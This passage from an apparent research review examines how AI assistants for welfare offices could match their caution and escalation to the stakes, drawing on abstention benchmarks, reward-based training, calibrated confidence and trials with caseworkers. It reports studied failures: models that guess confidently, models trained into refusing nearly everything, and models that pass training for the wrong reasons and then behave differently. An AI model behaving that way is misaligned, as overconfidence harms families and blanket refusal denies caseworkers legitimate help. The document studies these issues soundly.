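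How a prompt offers abstention may matter too. In the experiment with stated thresholds, Kumaran and colleagues described the fifth option as seeking advice from a model that knew all the answers, which is closer to escalation than to giving up. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) let models refuse a multiple-choice question by answering N. Its prompt stated the points for each outcome, and the settings ranged from losing eight points for an error and gaining one for a right answer to losing one and gaining eight.

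*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the frontier models it tested refused more as the penalty for errors grew, but not as much as they should have. The models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

Moon's own experiment separated the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the threshold. It used 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75 percent, the models abstained on an average of 20 percent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", that rose to 91 percent. But raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

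The jump to 91 percent came from the models responding to the new line, though an evaluator who saw only the jump might have concluded that they were taking the threshold seriously. On an average of 13.5 percent of the questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one, which makes no sense if its belief about the answer hasn't changed. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

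Larger open models compared the numbers better, but this didn't carry over to decisions about their own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that scale, yet its abstention rate rose by only about 3 percentage points when the threshold went from 50 to 90 percent.

The studies suggest that prompts can easily change how often a model abstains, and that some larger models also adjust in the right direction when the prompt states the required confidence. None of the studies tested the same frontier models with both RiskEval's prompt and one that states an explicit threshold, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the models. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while RiskEval used the smaller GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the sweeps includes a frontier model released in autumn 2026, and newer models may respond better.

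Until someone shows that models become more careful when errors are more serious, an office can use ordinary software, instead of the model, to compare the assistant's reported confidence with the office's threshold. Moon tried this with confidence scores corrected against questions with known answers. The models then answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as a sensible policy would, going from 46 percent at a threshold of 50 percent to 17 percent at 75 and 4 percent at 90.

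However, the correction has to be fitted on questions similar to those the system will answer. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure subjects, the system did worse at the 75 percent threshold than if it had never answered. A benefits office would therefore need a set of checked answers to the kinds of questions it handles, and would have to update them when the rules change.

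### When nobody states a penalty

An assistant usually has to infer from the situation how serious an error would be, because a caseworker doesn't tell it that a wrong answer loses 99 points. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to that by having models play poker. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Every player began with 1,000 chips, and the researchers raised the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200.

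Most of the models entered fewer hands as the price rose. Claude's entry rate fell the most, by almost five percentage points with each price increase. GPT-5.4, which initially played the most hands, mainly raised the bet less often. Gemini hardly changed, but it was already the most cautious player and had less room to cut back.

So models can respond to rising stakes without a scoring rule. But playing fewer hands isn't necessarily better poker, since players must still make compulsory bets in turn, and those bets grow too. Rong and colleagues measured how behaviour changed but not whether each change was wise. The models were also risking their own chips. In a benefits case, the loss falls on a family outside the conversation, and a model that protects its own chips might still overlook that family.

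### What a test of government information measures

The Open Data Institute, a UK research body, has built a benchmark much closer to benefits work. It consists of 22,066 questions and reference answers about benefits, tax, immigration and other subjects, drawn from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the UK government's website (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). A language model wrote the questions in the style of people asking for advice online. The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT 5.2, without giving them access to the website.

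The researchers' software scores a reply by splitting it into separate claims and checking each one against the reference answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's claims that the reference supports and the share of the reference's facts that the reply covers. For example, if the reference contains five facts and a reply makes six claims, five of which match those facts, the shares are 5/6 and 1, and the score is 0.91.

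This method reveals very poor answers that an average would hide. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. A claimant can't tell which kind she has received. The models also gave overlong answers, with an average of between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference answers. When the researchers showed them three short sample answers, six models became briefer, but five of those six also became less accurate.

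The models almost never declined to answer, with abstention rates from zero to 1.4 percent. The software that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so most of these rates are hard to distinguish from zero. A well-informed model should answer every question, because all the answers are on GOV.UK. Rarely abstaining becomes a problem when a model gives a very poor answer with no sign of doubt.

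However, the benchmark can't show whether a model is more careful when more is at stake, because it counts every claim equally. Among the errors the Open Data Institute lists, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrongly said that someone raising a child whose parents had died couldn't get Guardian's Allowance if they received other benefits for the child. The first mistake might waste an application, while the second could cost a family its allowance for years. If either were the sixth claim in the reply above, the reply would score 0.91, the same as if that claim were a wrong opening time.

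The benchmark doesn't measure appropriate caution either. If a reply contains an answer and a disclaimer, the software counts it as an answer and gives no credit when the doubt is justified. Majithia and colleagues also adjusted their prompts so that the reference answers wouldn't send people to other authorities unnecessarily. That makes facts easier to check, but a true statement missing from the reference counts as unsupported, so an assistant that rightly advised a claimant to see an immigration adviser first could lose points.

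### Matched cases

A test for a benefits office should keep the question the same and change only the consequences of an error. Suppose a caseworker asks, in two cases, whether the $200 an applicant received from her aunt counts as income. In the first case, the household's other income is already $400 over the SNAP limit, so the answer can't change the decision. In the second, it is $150 under the limit, so counting the gift would make the household lose its whole benefit.

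The rule and the evidence about the gift are the same in both cases, so a good assistant should give the same answer with the same probability and vary only its caution. For the household that is over the limit anyway, a brief mention of the doubt is enough. The other case warrants a phone call and perhaps escalation.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) describes a benchmark called AgentAbstain, which has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a small change turns a task that an AI agent should carry out into one where it should hold back. A welfare test would instead change how much harm an error does and leave the assistant to work out how cautious to be.

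The files should convey the stakes through ordinary facts, like the income figure, rather than a label such as "high-stakes case". In a small experiment, Xiao found that a model's decision to hold back can depend more on warning words than on the facts they describe. To check for this, the test can add the word "urgent" to some harmless files and describe some serious ones in a routine tone. An assistant that escalates because of the word would then do badly on both kinds of file.

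The file also has to contain the facts that determine the stakes, such as the letter that HMRC is about to post to a wrong address. If the assistant wouldn't see that letter in the real office, the fault lies in the office's software, not in the model. Since a model can reply differently each time, the testers should run each file several times and compare the difference in replies between the paired files with the variation between runs of the same file.

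### Scoring two assistants with equal accuracy

Suppose an office tests two assistants on 100 such pairs, 200 cases in all. For simplicity, assume an error costs $100 in the low-stakes version and $3,000 in the high-stakes version, an escalation costs $30, and the reviewer is always right. Of the 100 questions, 60 are clear, and both assistants get them right. The other 40 are doubtful, and each assistant has a 75 percent chance of getting each one right, so each gets 10 wrong in each version.

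For a doubtful question, the expected cost of acting alone is $25 in the low-stakes version and $750 in the high-stakes one. The assistant should therefore escalate the 40 doubtful high-stakes cases and handle the other 160 alone. A *missed escalation* is one of the 40 that the assistant handles alone, and a *needless escalation* is one of the 160 that it escalates.

Suppose Assistant A ignores the stakes and escalates half of the doubtful cases in each version, while Assistant B escalates 36 of the doubtful high-stakes cases and 4 of the doubtful low-stakes ones. If the errors are spread evenly among the doubtful cases, A catches five errors in each version, while B catches nine of the serious errors and one of the minor ones.

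| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right before review | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Cases escalated | 40 | 40 |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 10 |
| Missed escalations | 20 of 40 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Needless escalations | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
| Cost of the remaining errors | $15,500 | $3,900 |
| Cost of escalations | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Total cost | $16,700 | $5,100 |

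The two assistants have the same overall accuracy and escalate the same number of cases, but when errors are weighted by severity, A does more than three times as much damage as the other. The office can use the two escalation rates to see why and identify what to fix.

The testers should decide which cases need escalation before they see the results. If they instead counted an escalation as needless whenever the assistant's answer turned out to be right, they would penalize B for three-quarters of its escalations, including 27 of the 36 high-stakes ones. An office that used that score would push its assistant to take chances with families' benefits.

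A third assistant that escalated all 200 cases would make no errors and cost $6,000, only slightly more than B. The difference is small only because half of the test cases are high-stakes. If the real office handles 10,000 low-stakes cases for every 100 high-stakes ones, escalating everything would cost $303,000, compared with about $106,000 for B. The office should recalculate the totals for its own mix of cases and include the cost of waiting to claimants. It should also replace the assumption that reviewers make no errors with error rates from trials with real officials.

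The test also needs enough cases that call for escalation. If the model misses four out of 40, its measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 23 percent. To estimate the rate to within three percentage points, the office would need about 400 such cases.

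## How could a model be trained to match its caution to the stakes?

Scores that show whether an assistant is too bold or too cautious can also be used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, software gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Since stating a penalty in the prompt works only sometimes, several research groups have built the penalty into the reward instead. Their models abstained more when the penalties for errors were larger, but the experiments used puzzles, mathematics, trivia and exam questions, which software can mark instantly, and benefit decisions have no such answer key.

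### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

The usual reward is one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right about the aunt's gift, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of marking, whatever the model believes about the answer. In the paper's example of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that admits when it is unsure.

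The benchmarks that developers compete on have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give some, but under its marking guide, an admission of ignorance could still score below a fair answer containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for invented facts wouldn't help much, because developers would still gain more from guessing on the main benchmarks, so they want the main benchmarks to state the confidence targets described earlier.

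Stating the target matters because a model that doesn't know the penalty for a wrong answer has to settle on one level of caution. Such a model can't be best at every penalty unless it is always right, whereas a single model that knows the penalty could in principle be best at all of them. A benefits assistant needs this flexibility because one request may concern an address and the next the termination of benefits.

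### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi and colleagues propose a training method called Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of problems and add an instruction that permits "I don't know".
2. Have the model write eight responses to each problem.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and give it +1, 0 or −λ. A response in the wrong format loses a further λ/2.
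4. Adjust the model towards the responses that scored above the average for their problem.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. Otherwise the best policy is the one from the exam-marking rule.

The first experiment used logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each penalty. With no penalty, the model got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2 percent wrong, and it abstained on most of the hard puzzles but few of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles early in training, but this later fell to about 10 percent.

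At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, probably because a model that always abstains gives no answers, so training can't reward the ones that would have earned points. An agency that sets a very high penalty from the start to get a very cautious assistant might get a useless one.

The second experiment trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent and increased abstention to about 34 percent.

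| Penalty (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 1 in training lost about one right answer per 100 problems and avoided five wrong ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 lost 19 right answers and avoided only 2.5 wrong ones, or nearly eight right answers lost for each error avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but not if it is five times as bad. The model trained without a penalty correctly answered 75 percent of the problems on which the most cautious model abstained.

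In a third experiment, on medical exam questions, the small model knew much less. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7 percent of the questions and got 87 percent of those right. With a penalty of 10, which requires 91 percent confidence, it abstained on 99.6 percent. The training made the model more cautious but couldn't supply the missing medical knowledge. An assistant that knew its state's benefit rules badly would likewise learn to refer almost everything, which would be the right policy but would make it useless to the office.

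The reward also doesn't depend on the reason a model gives for abstaining, though a caseworker needs to be told which fact is missing. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 of the abstentions on the logic puzzles, and in 59 percent the model cited effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long".

### One model for mixed work

Keeping a separate model for each penalty is awkward when one caseworker may ask about an address, a gift and a termination in the same hour. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore also trained a single model on the MATH problems, with each prompt stating a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

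The single model could earn a fairly high reward without using the stated penalty. If it behaves the same way at every penalty, its expected reward depends only on the average penalty, so it can learn one level of caution for all cases. If that average is 3.6, it would answer whenever it is more than 78 percent sure. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, including a 5 percent reviewer error rate, the right thresholds are 65 percent for a routine record and 94 percent for a termination. An assistant using the 78 percent threshold would therefore refer some address changes needlessly and act alone on some terminations that an official should review.

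*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar failure to the arithmetic of a common training method. The method subtracts the average reward of a group of responses from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are +1 and −1. If the penalty is 9, they are +1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both sets become +1 and −1, so the difference in penalty disappears.

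He and colleagues removed the division. Questions with large penalties could then have dominated the training, so they shrank all the rewards for such questions by a common factor, which doesn't change the best decision. They introduced the shrinking gradually. Across eight benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19 percent of questions when prompted for 10 percent accuracy and 49 percent when prompted for 90 percent.

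One model can learn to follow a stated target, but it doesn't reliably meet it. When the prompt set a target of 90 percent accuracy, only about 81 percent of the answers were right. The model generally met its targets on difficult competition mathematics but missed them by an average of 38 percentage points on a test of obscure facts. Questions about a state's gift rule are probably more like the obscure facts.

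Mohamadi and colleagues' training method left out the division, so the division can't explain why their single model responded so weakly. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, describe another obstacle. If all the sampled responses to a question attempt an answer, comparing them shows which answers are better but not whether "I don't know" would have been better still. The model has to try both answering and abstaining before it can learn when to do each.

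*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also trains a single model to adjust, but gives it a risk level instead of an accuracy target. At a level of 0.1, for instance, training improves the average reward of the worst tenth of the model's responses. This could suit benefits work, where a few bad answers may do most of the harm, if the reward measures that harm properly.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

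Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, a developer can train it to give an answer together with an accurate probability, and let somebody else decide what to do with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for badly stated confidence to the usual reward. If the model states a confidence q, the reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

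Suppose the answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.40 if it states 100 percent confidence and 0.49, the maximum, if it states 70 percent. In general, when an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

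If the penalty for inaccurate confidence can grow without limit, as a logarithmic one can, a model may get a higher reward by giving an answer it can identify as wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several passages, after removing some of those passages. Under ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap fell to 3 points, and accuracy was 62 percent instead of 63. On other kinds of question, the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 under ordinary training. A benefits office that bought a model trained on encyclopaedia questions would probably see a gap closer to 21 points than to 3.

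The confidence figures also separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69 percent of the time. When He and colleagues trained a model with this method, its stated confidence came only in steps of 10 percentage points. An office that requires 94 percent confidence for terminations couldn't apply that threshold precisely, because answers marked 90 would go to an official and only those marked 100 would pass.

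Mohamadi and colleagues used MATH to compare a model trained to abstain with one trained in the style of Damani and colleagues, whose answers they withheld when its stated confidence was too low for the penalty. With no penalty, the two approaches scored about the same. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers to fewer than 3 percent of the problems, but the model trained to abstain got 63 percent right and the other only 43 percent, because stated confidence was too coarse a guide when the required threshold was high.

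Calibrated confidence still has an advantage for an agency. The model's probability doesn't depend on the stakes, so the agency can change its threshold without retraining the model, and an auditor can check both the probability and the threshold.

### Training on written principles

These rewards don't measure other parts of caution, such as whether the assistant left a judgement to the caseworker, named the missing fact or chose a reversible step. Developers try to teach such behaviour through written principles, typically by having people or another model grade responses against those principles.

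OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company uses the Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation. The Spec tells models that take actions to prefer reversible steps, keep their actions in proportion to the objective, and avoid bad surprises, while balancing these aims against finishing the task quickly. An assistant that had learned to do this might handle terminations with care even if nobody had trained it on them.

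Principles can guide a model in cases that no one has scored, but they don't set a numerical threshold for how sure it should be. They are also harder to teach reliably. OpenAI lists reasons why its models don't fully follow its own document: training can lag behind a new version, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. For example, if graders reward an assistant for adding a warning to every termination, it might learn to add warnings whenever the word "termination" appears.

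An agency could use principles to guide how the model words its doubts and which questions it asks, because a clumsy reply there does limited harm. The agency would want a measurable threshold for deciding when the model can act alone.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An agency can leave the model unchanged and use ordinary software to compare the model's confidence with a threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this with ten models on very hard expert questions. At high penalties, the models' scores rose by 0.31 to 0.69 points but stayed below zero, on a scale where a wrong answer loses almost one point.

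A separate estimate of confidence can work better than training a model to abstain. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only for accuracy, then fitted a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was right. They compared this with three methods that train models to abstain, with each system answering the same share of questions. With the probe, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with the best of the three methods, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with the others. However, the probe did better than the best method in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

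Zhang and colleagues also worked out why training a model to abstain had seemed to help. With the best method, the original model would have wrongly answered about 84 percent of the questions on which the trained model abstained. Filtering the original model's answers with a good confidence estimate did equally well. The trained model made fewer errors overall because training had improved its answers, not because it was better at identifying doubtful ones.

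This seems to conflict with Mohamadi and colleagues' result on MATH, where training to abstain clearly worked better at high penalties. But they used the confidence the model stated and tested it on mathematics questions, while Zhang and colleagues used a probe and factual questions. The quality of the confidence estimate probably matters more than where the threshold is applied.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Terven and colleagues tested a separate selector that needs only the question and the proposed answer. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to predict whether the original's answers to trivia questions were right. The selector let through more answers than a filter based on the original model's own confidence (31 percent instead of 20), with a lower error rate (14.5 percent instead of 23). Training three selectors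 took less than two hours on one machine. Their attempts to teach the model itself through reinforcement learning gave no clear improvement, though they used only 504 questions.

The selector did much worse on a second set of questions from a different source. When it was supposed to release only answers with at least an 85 percent chance of being right, 34 percent of those it released were wrong. The system's average score over the two thresholds tested was lower than if it had never answered. An office would have to refit the selector when the benefit rules change, as it would with the corrected confidence scores that Moon tested.

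Software outside the model can also route requests differently. Abbas and colleagues propose first checking how much harm an error could do and whether the action is irreversible, as well as how hard the question is. The system can still escalate the request later if documents conflict or a second check finds a problem. In their example, an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without separate authorisation. The proposal is an untested framework, so it doesn't show how many errors this would prevent.

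Routing can also undo a model's caution. Mohamadi and colleagues put each question to their most cautious model first and passed the ones it declined to a less cautious model. On MATH this raised the share of right answers from 63 to 90 percent, but wrong answers rose from under 3 to 10 percent, almost as many as from the model trained with no penalty. That trade-off may be acceptable for a low-stakes question, but in a termination case, any question the cautious model declines should go to an official instead of another model.

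### What would count as a right answer in welfare work?

All these methods need many cases marked right or wrong, even if only to fit a selector. Agencies could get these most obviously from quality-control reviews, appeals and expert ratings, but a model would learn a different mistake from each source.

Quality-control reviews sample cases at random, so they don't depend on who complains. But the SNAP payment error rate leaves out wrongful refusals, so a model trained on it would learn to refuse doubtful cases. The training data should therefore include the separate reviews of refused, ended and suspended benefits. The agency would have to label one of these cases as an error only if reviewers found that the decision was wrong. In 2023 they found some fault in 44.5 percent of the cases but a wrong decision in only 17 percent. If every fault counted as a wrong decision, about six in ten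 of the marked errors would be correct decisions with procedural faults, such as a bad letter or a late date.

When someone doesn't appeal a wrong decision, the error goes unrecorded. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 170 of them wrongly, and 17 of those appeal and win. A model trained to treat every other refusal as correct would learn that 98.3 percent of refusals are right, when only 83 percent are. If the threshold for acting alone were 94 percent, the model would then make these refusals itself instead of referring them.

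The bias can also differ between groups. If the agency wrongly refuses 17 percent of both English and Spanish speakers, but 20 percent of the wronged English speakers appeal and only 5 percent of the Spanish speakers do, the recorded error rates will be 3.4 and 0.85 percent, even if every appeal succeeds. The model would learn to be less cautious with the people least likely to appeal its mistakes. A successful appeal isn't always evidence of a bad decision, since the claimant may have brought a document that the caseworker never saw. It would be better to use such a case to teach the assistant to ask for the document.

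*Expert ratings.* Experts can judge things that the other sources miss, such as whether a doubt was worth raising. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to sound sure. An agency could reduce this bias by having one expert decide the right answer without seeing the assistant's reply, and another judge whether the reply's caution suited the case. Experts can also share a misreading of the rules, which the model would then learn.

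Automatic marking is cheaper but adds errors. Terven and colleagues marked answers by comparing their wording with a list. A human reviewer working with ChatGPT checked 150 responses and found 40 right answers that the software had marked wrong. The sample wasn't designed to estimate the overall error rate, but training on these mistakes would teach a model to abstain on questions it can answer.

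Once an assistant is in use, it also affects which cases get checked. An official examines every case it escalates but perhaps none of the cases it handles alone, so its confident mistakes may never enter the training data. An agency can correct for this by checking a random sample of the cases the assistant handles alone. If there are 50,000 of these and each check costs $30, checking 1 percent would cost $15,000. Serious but rare decisions need a higher sampling rate, because 1 percent of 2,000 terminations is only 20 cases.

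### Putting a price on escalation

Reinforced Hesitation gives abstention a reward of zero, as if it cost nothing, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave penalties for unnecessary abstention to future work. The simplest correction is to charge c points for every escalation. Answering is then better when

p − λ(1 − p) > −c, which means p > (λ − c)/(1 + λ).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, deducting half a point for abstaining lowers the confidence the model needs to answer from 90 to 85 percent. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a positive reward for abstaining, equal to the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question on. Lowering that reward makes the model abstain less often.

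An agency can calculate the charge from its own costs. With the earlier illustrative figures, including the reviewer's 5 percent error rate, the rewards would be:

| | Routine record | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −3,000 |
| Escalation | −35 | −180 |

Each escalation carries the same penalty for a given type of decision, so nobody has to decide afterwards which ones were needless. Over many cases, the model learns when escalating is worth the penalty.

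Terminations would dominate training under these rewards, which is the problem He and colleagues met. Dividing each column by its penalty for a wrong answer makes that penalty 1 in both columns and leaves the thresholds unchanged. But the result is equivalent to the fully shrunken version of He and colleagues' reward. When they used that version throughout training, their model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the target. The agency would have to start with the large differences and reduce them gradually, as they did.

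A model can still end up referring everything. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains AI agents that search for information, guards against this by estimating how often the model gets each question right. It uses those estimates to calculate what share of each batch the model should refuse, then adjusts the reward for refusing so that the model doesn't stray too far from that share. Because the calculation uses only the difficulty of the questions, a benefits agency would need a separate expected share for each level of stakes. Otherwise the model would look over-cautious on a batch full of terminations compared with a batch of address changes.

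The right penalty for escalation also changes over time, for instance when a backlog makes families wait longer. An agency that applies the threshold in separate software can update it the same day, but if the old penalty was trained into the model, the agency has to retrain the model.

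## Does passing a case to a human make the decision safer?

Escalation helps a claimant only if the person who takes over decides better than the assistant would have. The threshold formula accounts for this with h, the share of referred cases that the human gets wrong. Most of the examples so far have set h at 5 percent for convenience. Experiments with caseworkers and officials suggest that h can be much higher, and that it depends on what the assistant shows them and how long they have to review the case.

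### 125 caseworkers and a simulated chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how a chatbot's advice changes the answers of people who help SNAP applicants. They built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, based on mistakes that auditors find in real cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two experts in SNAP quality control confirmed each answer. One question is about whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income. The correct answer is that it does, and chatbots usually give that answer.

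Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles each answered 45 of the questions without looking anything up. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had picked correct and incorrect suggestions in advance to set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
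|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The questions covered points that trained agency staff get wrong, which may explain why people with an average of four years' experience scored only 49 percent, when guessing would score 20 to 25 percent. The participants advise people on many programmes and don't decide claims, so their scores are not an estimate of h for an adjudicator.

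Even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers a little on average. The gains levelled off once the chatbot was right more than about 80 percent of the time, because caseworkers often ignored good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. They said they followed the advice about 70 percent of the time, and they agreed with good chatbots no more often than with bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). Having these caseworkers check a good chatbot's answers would have made the results worse, because they scored lower than the chatbot did.

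Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider unused good advice a much larger problem than bad advice that people follow. That may be true if all questions count equally, but one wrong answer about whether a family qualifies can matter more than several about paperwork. The researchers suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot for the most consequential questions. Avoiding it would be a mistake unless caseworkers had time to look up the answer properly, because they got only 22 percent of the hard questions right without advice.

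### Wrong advice on easy questions

For 35 of the questions, the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion as well as a right one, so they could compare the effects.

| Difficulty for unaided caseworkers | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, where caseworkers needed no help. Their accuracy fell from 75 to 30 percent, a drop of about 60 percent rather than the roughly two-thirds reported in the paper. This result rests on only four questions, and the experts had deliberately chosen the most plausible wrong answers. Still, the caseworkers plainly gave up answers they would have got right without the advice.

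By these figures, advice on an easy question helps only if it is right more than about 81 percent of the time, because right advice adds about 10 points and wrong advice removes 45. On a hard question, being right 17 percent of the time is enough. Nava's real chatbot got 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76 percent when it had to answer a set of them in its own words. An assistant that is right 76 percent of the time could therefore help staff with obscure deductions but mislead them about rules they already know.

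Regardless of the stakes, the assistant should be more cautious about volunteering an answer when the person asking probably knows it. The office would have to measure what its staff know, because "easy" and "hard" here refer to how difficult the questions are for caseworkers, not for the chatbot.

### Colorado's adjudicators

Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado decide claims. Magesh and colleagues worked with the state's labour department on a tool that helps adjudicators write follow-up questions, for example when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. One model suggests topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics, and another model drafts questions about them.

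Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims that had begun as resignations. They worked with it one week and without it the next, and produced 788 drafts. Six people from the department's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But the average drafting time fell by only 4 seconds, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with its help. In complicated cases, adjudicators saved time on drafting but spent it editing the result. Questionnaires also grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3, which gives claimants a little more to answer.

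Without the control group, the tool would have looked much better. In 54 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the department had originally sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the original questions. But reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been better than average, or they may have done better because they had no backlog and knew that somebody would judge their work. If the lack of a backlog explains the improvement, more time per case would help claimants as much as the software did.

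The tool may have made adjudicators' drafts more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. This could matter more to claimants than a small rise in average quality, because the questions they get would depend less on which adjudicator handles the case. A result from two people is too weak to rely on, but it is a reason to run a trial with new recruits.

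Colorado also gives some evidence in favour of human review. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and almost never threw it away, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the raw ones. The adjudicators were improving a list of questions with the whole claim in front of them, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers had to accept or reject a finished answer from memory. But the Colorado trial didn't measure whether the final decisions were correct. The model was also small (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) because the data had to stay on the state's own systems, and a newer model might leave less to edit.

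### Do officials follow algorithms too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with members of the public on easy identification tasks where the AI's advice was wrong. An estimated 8 percent of the cadets and 18 percent of the members of the public followed the bad advice. The difference might be due to training or to the sort of person who becomes a cadet.

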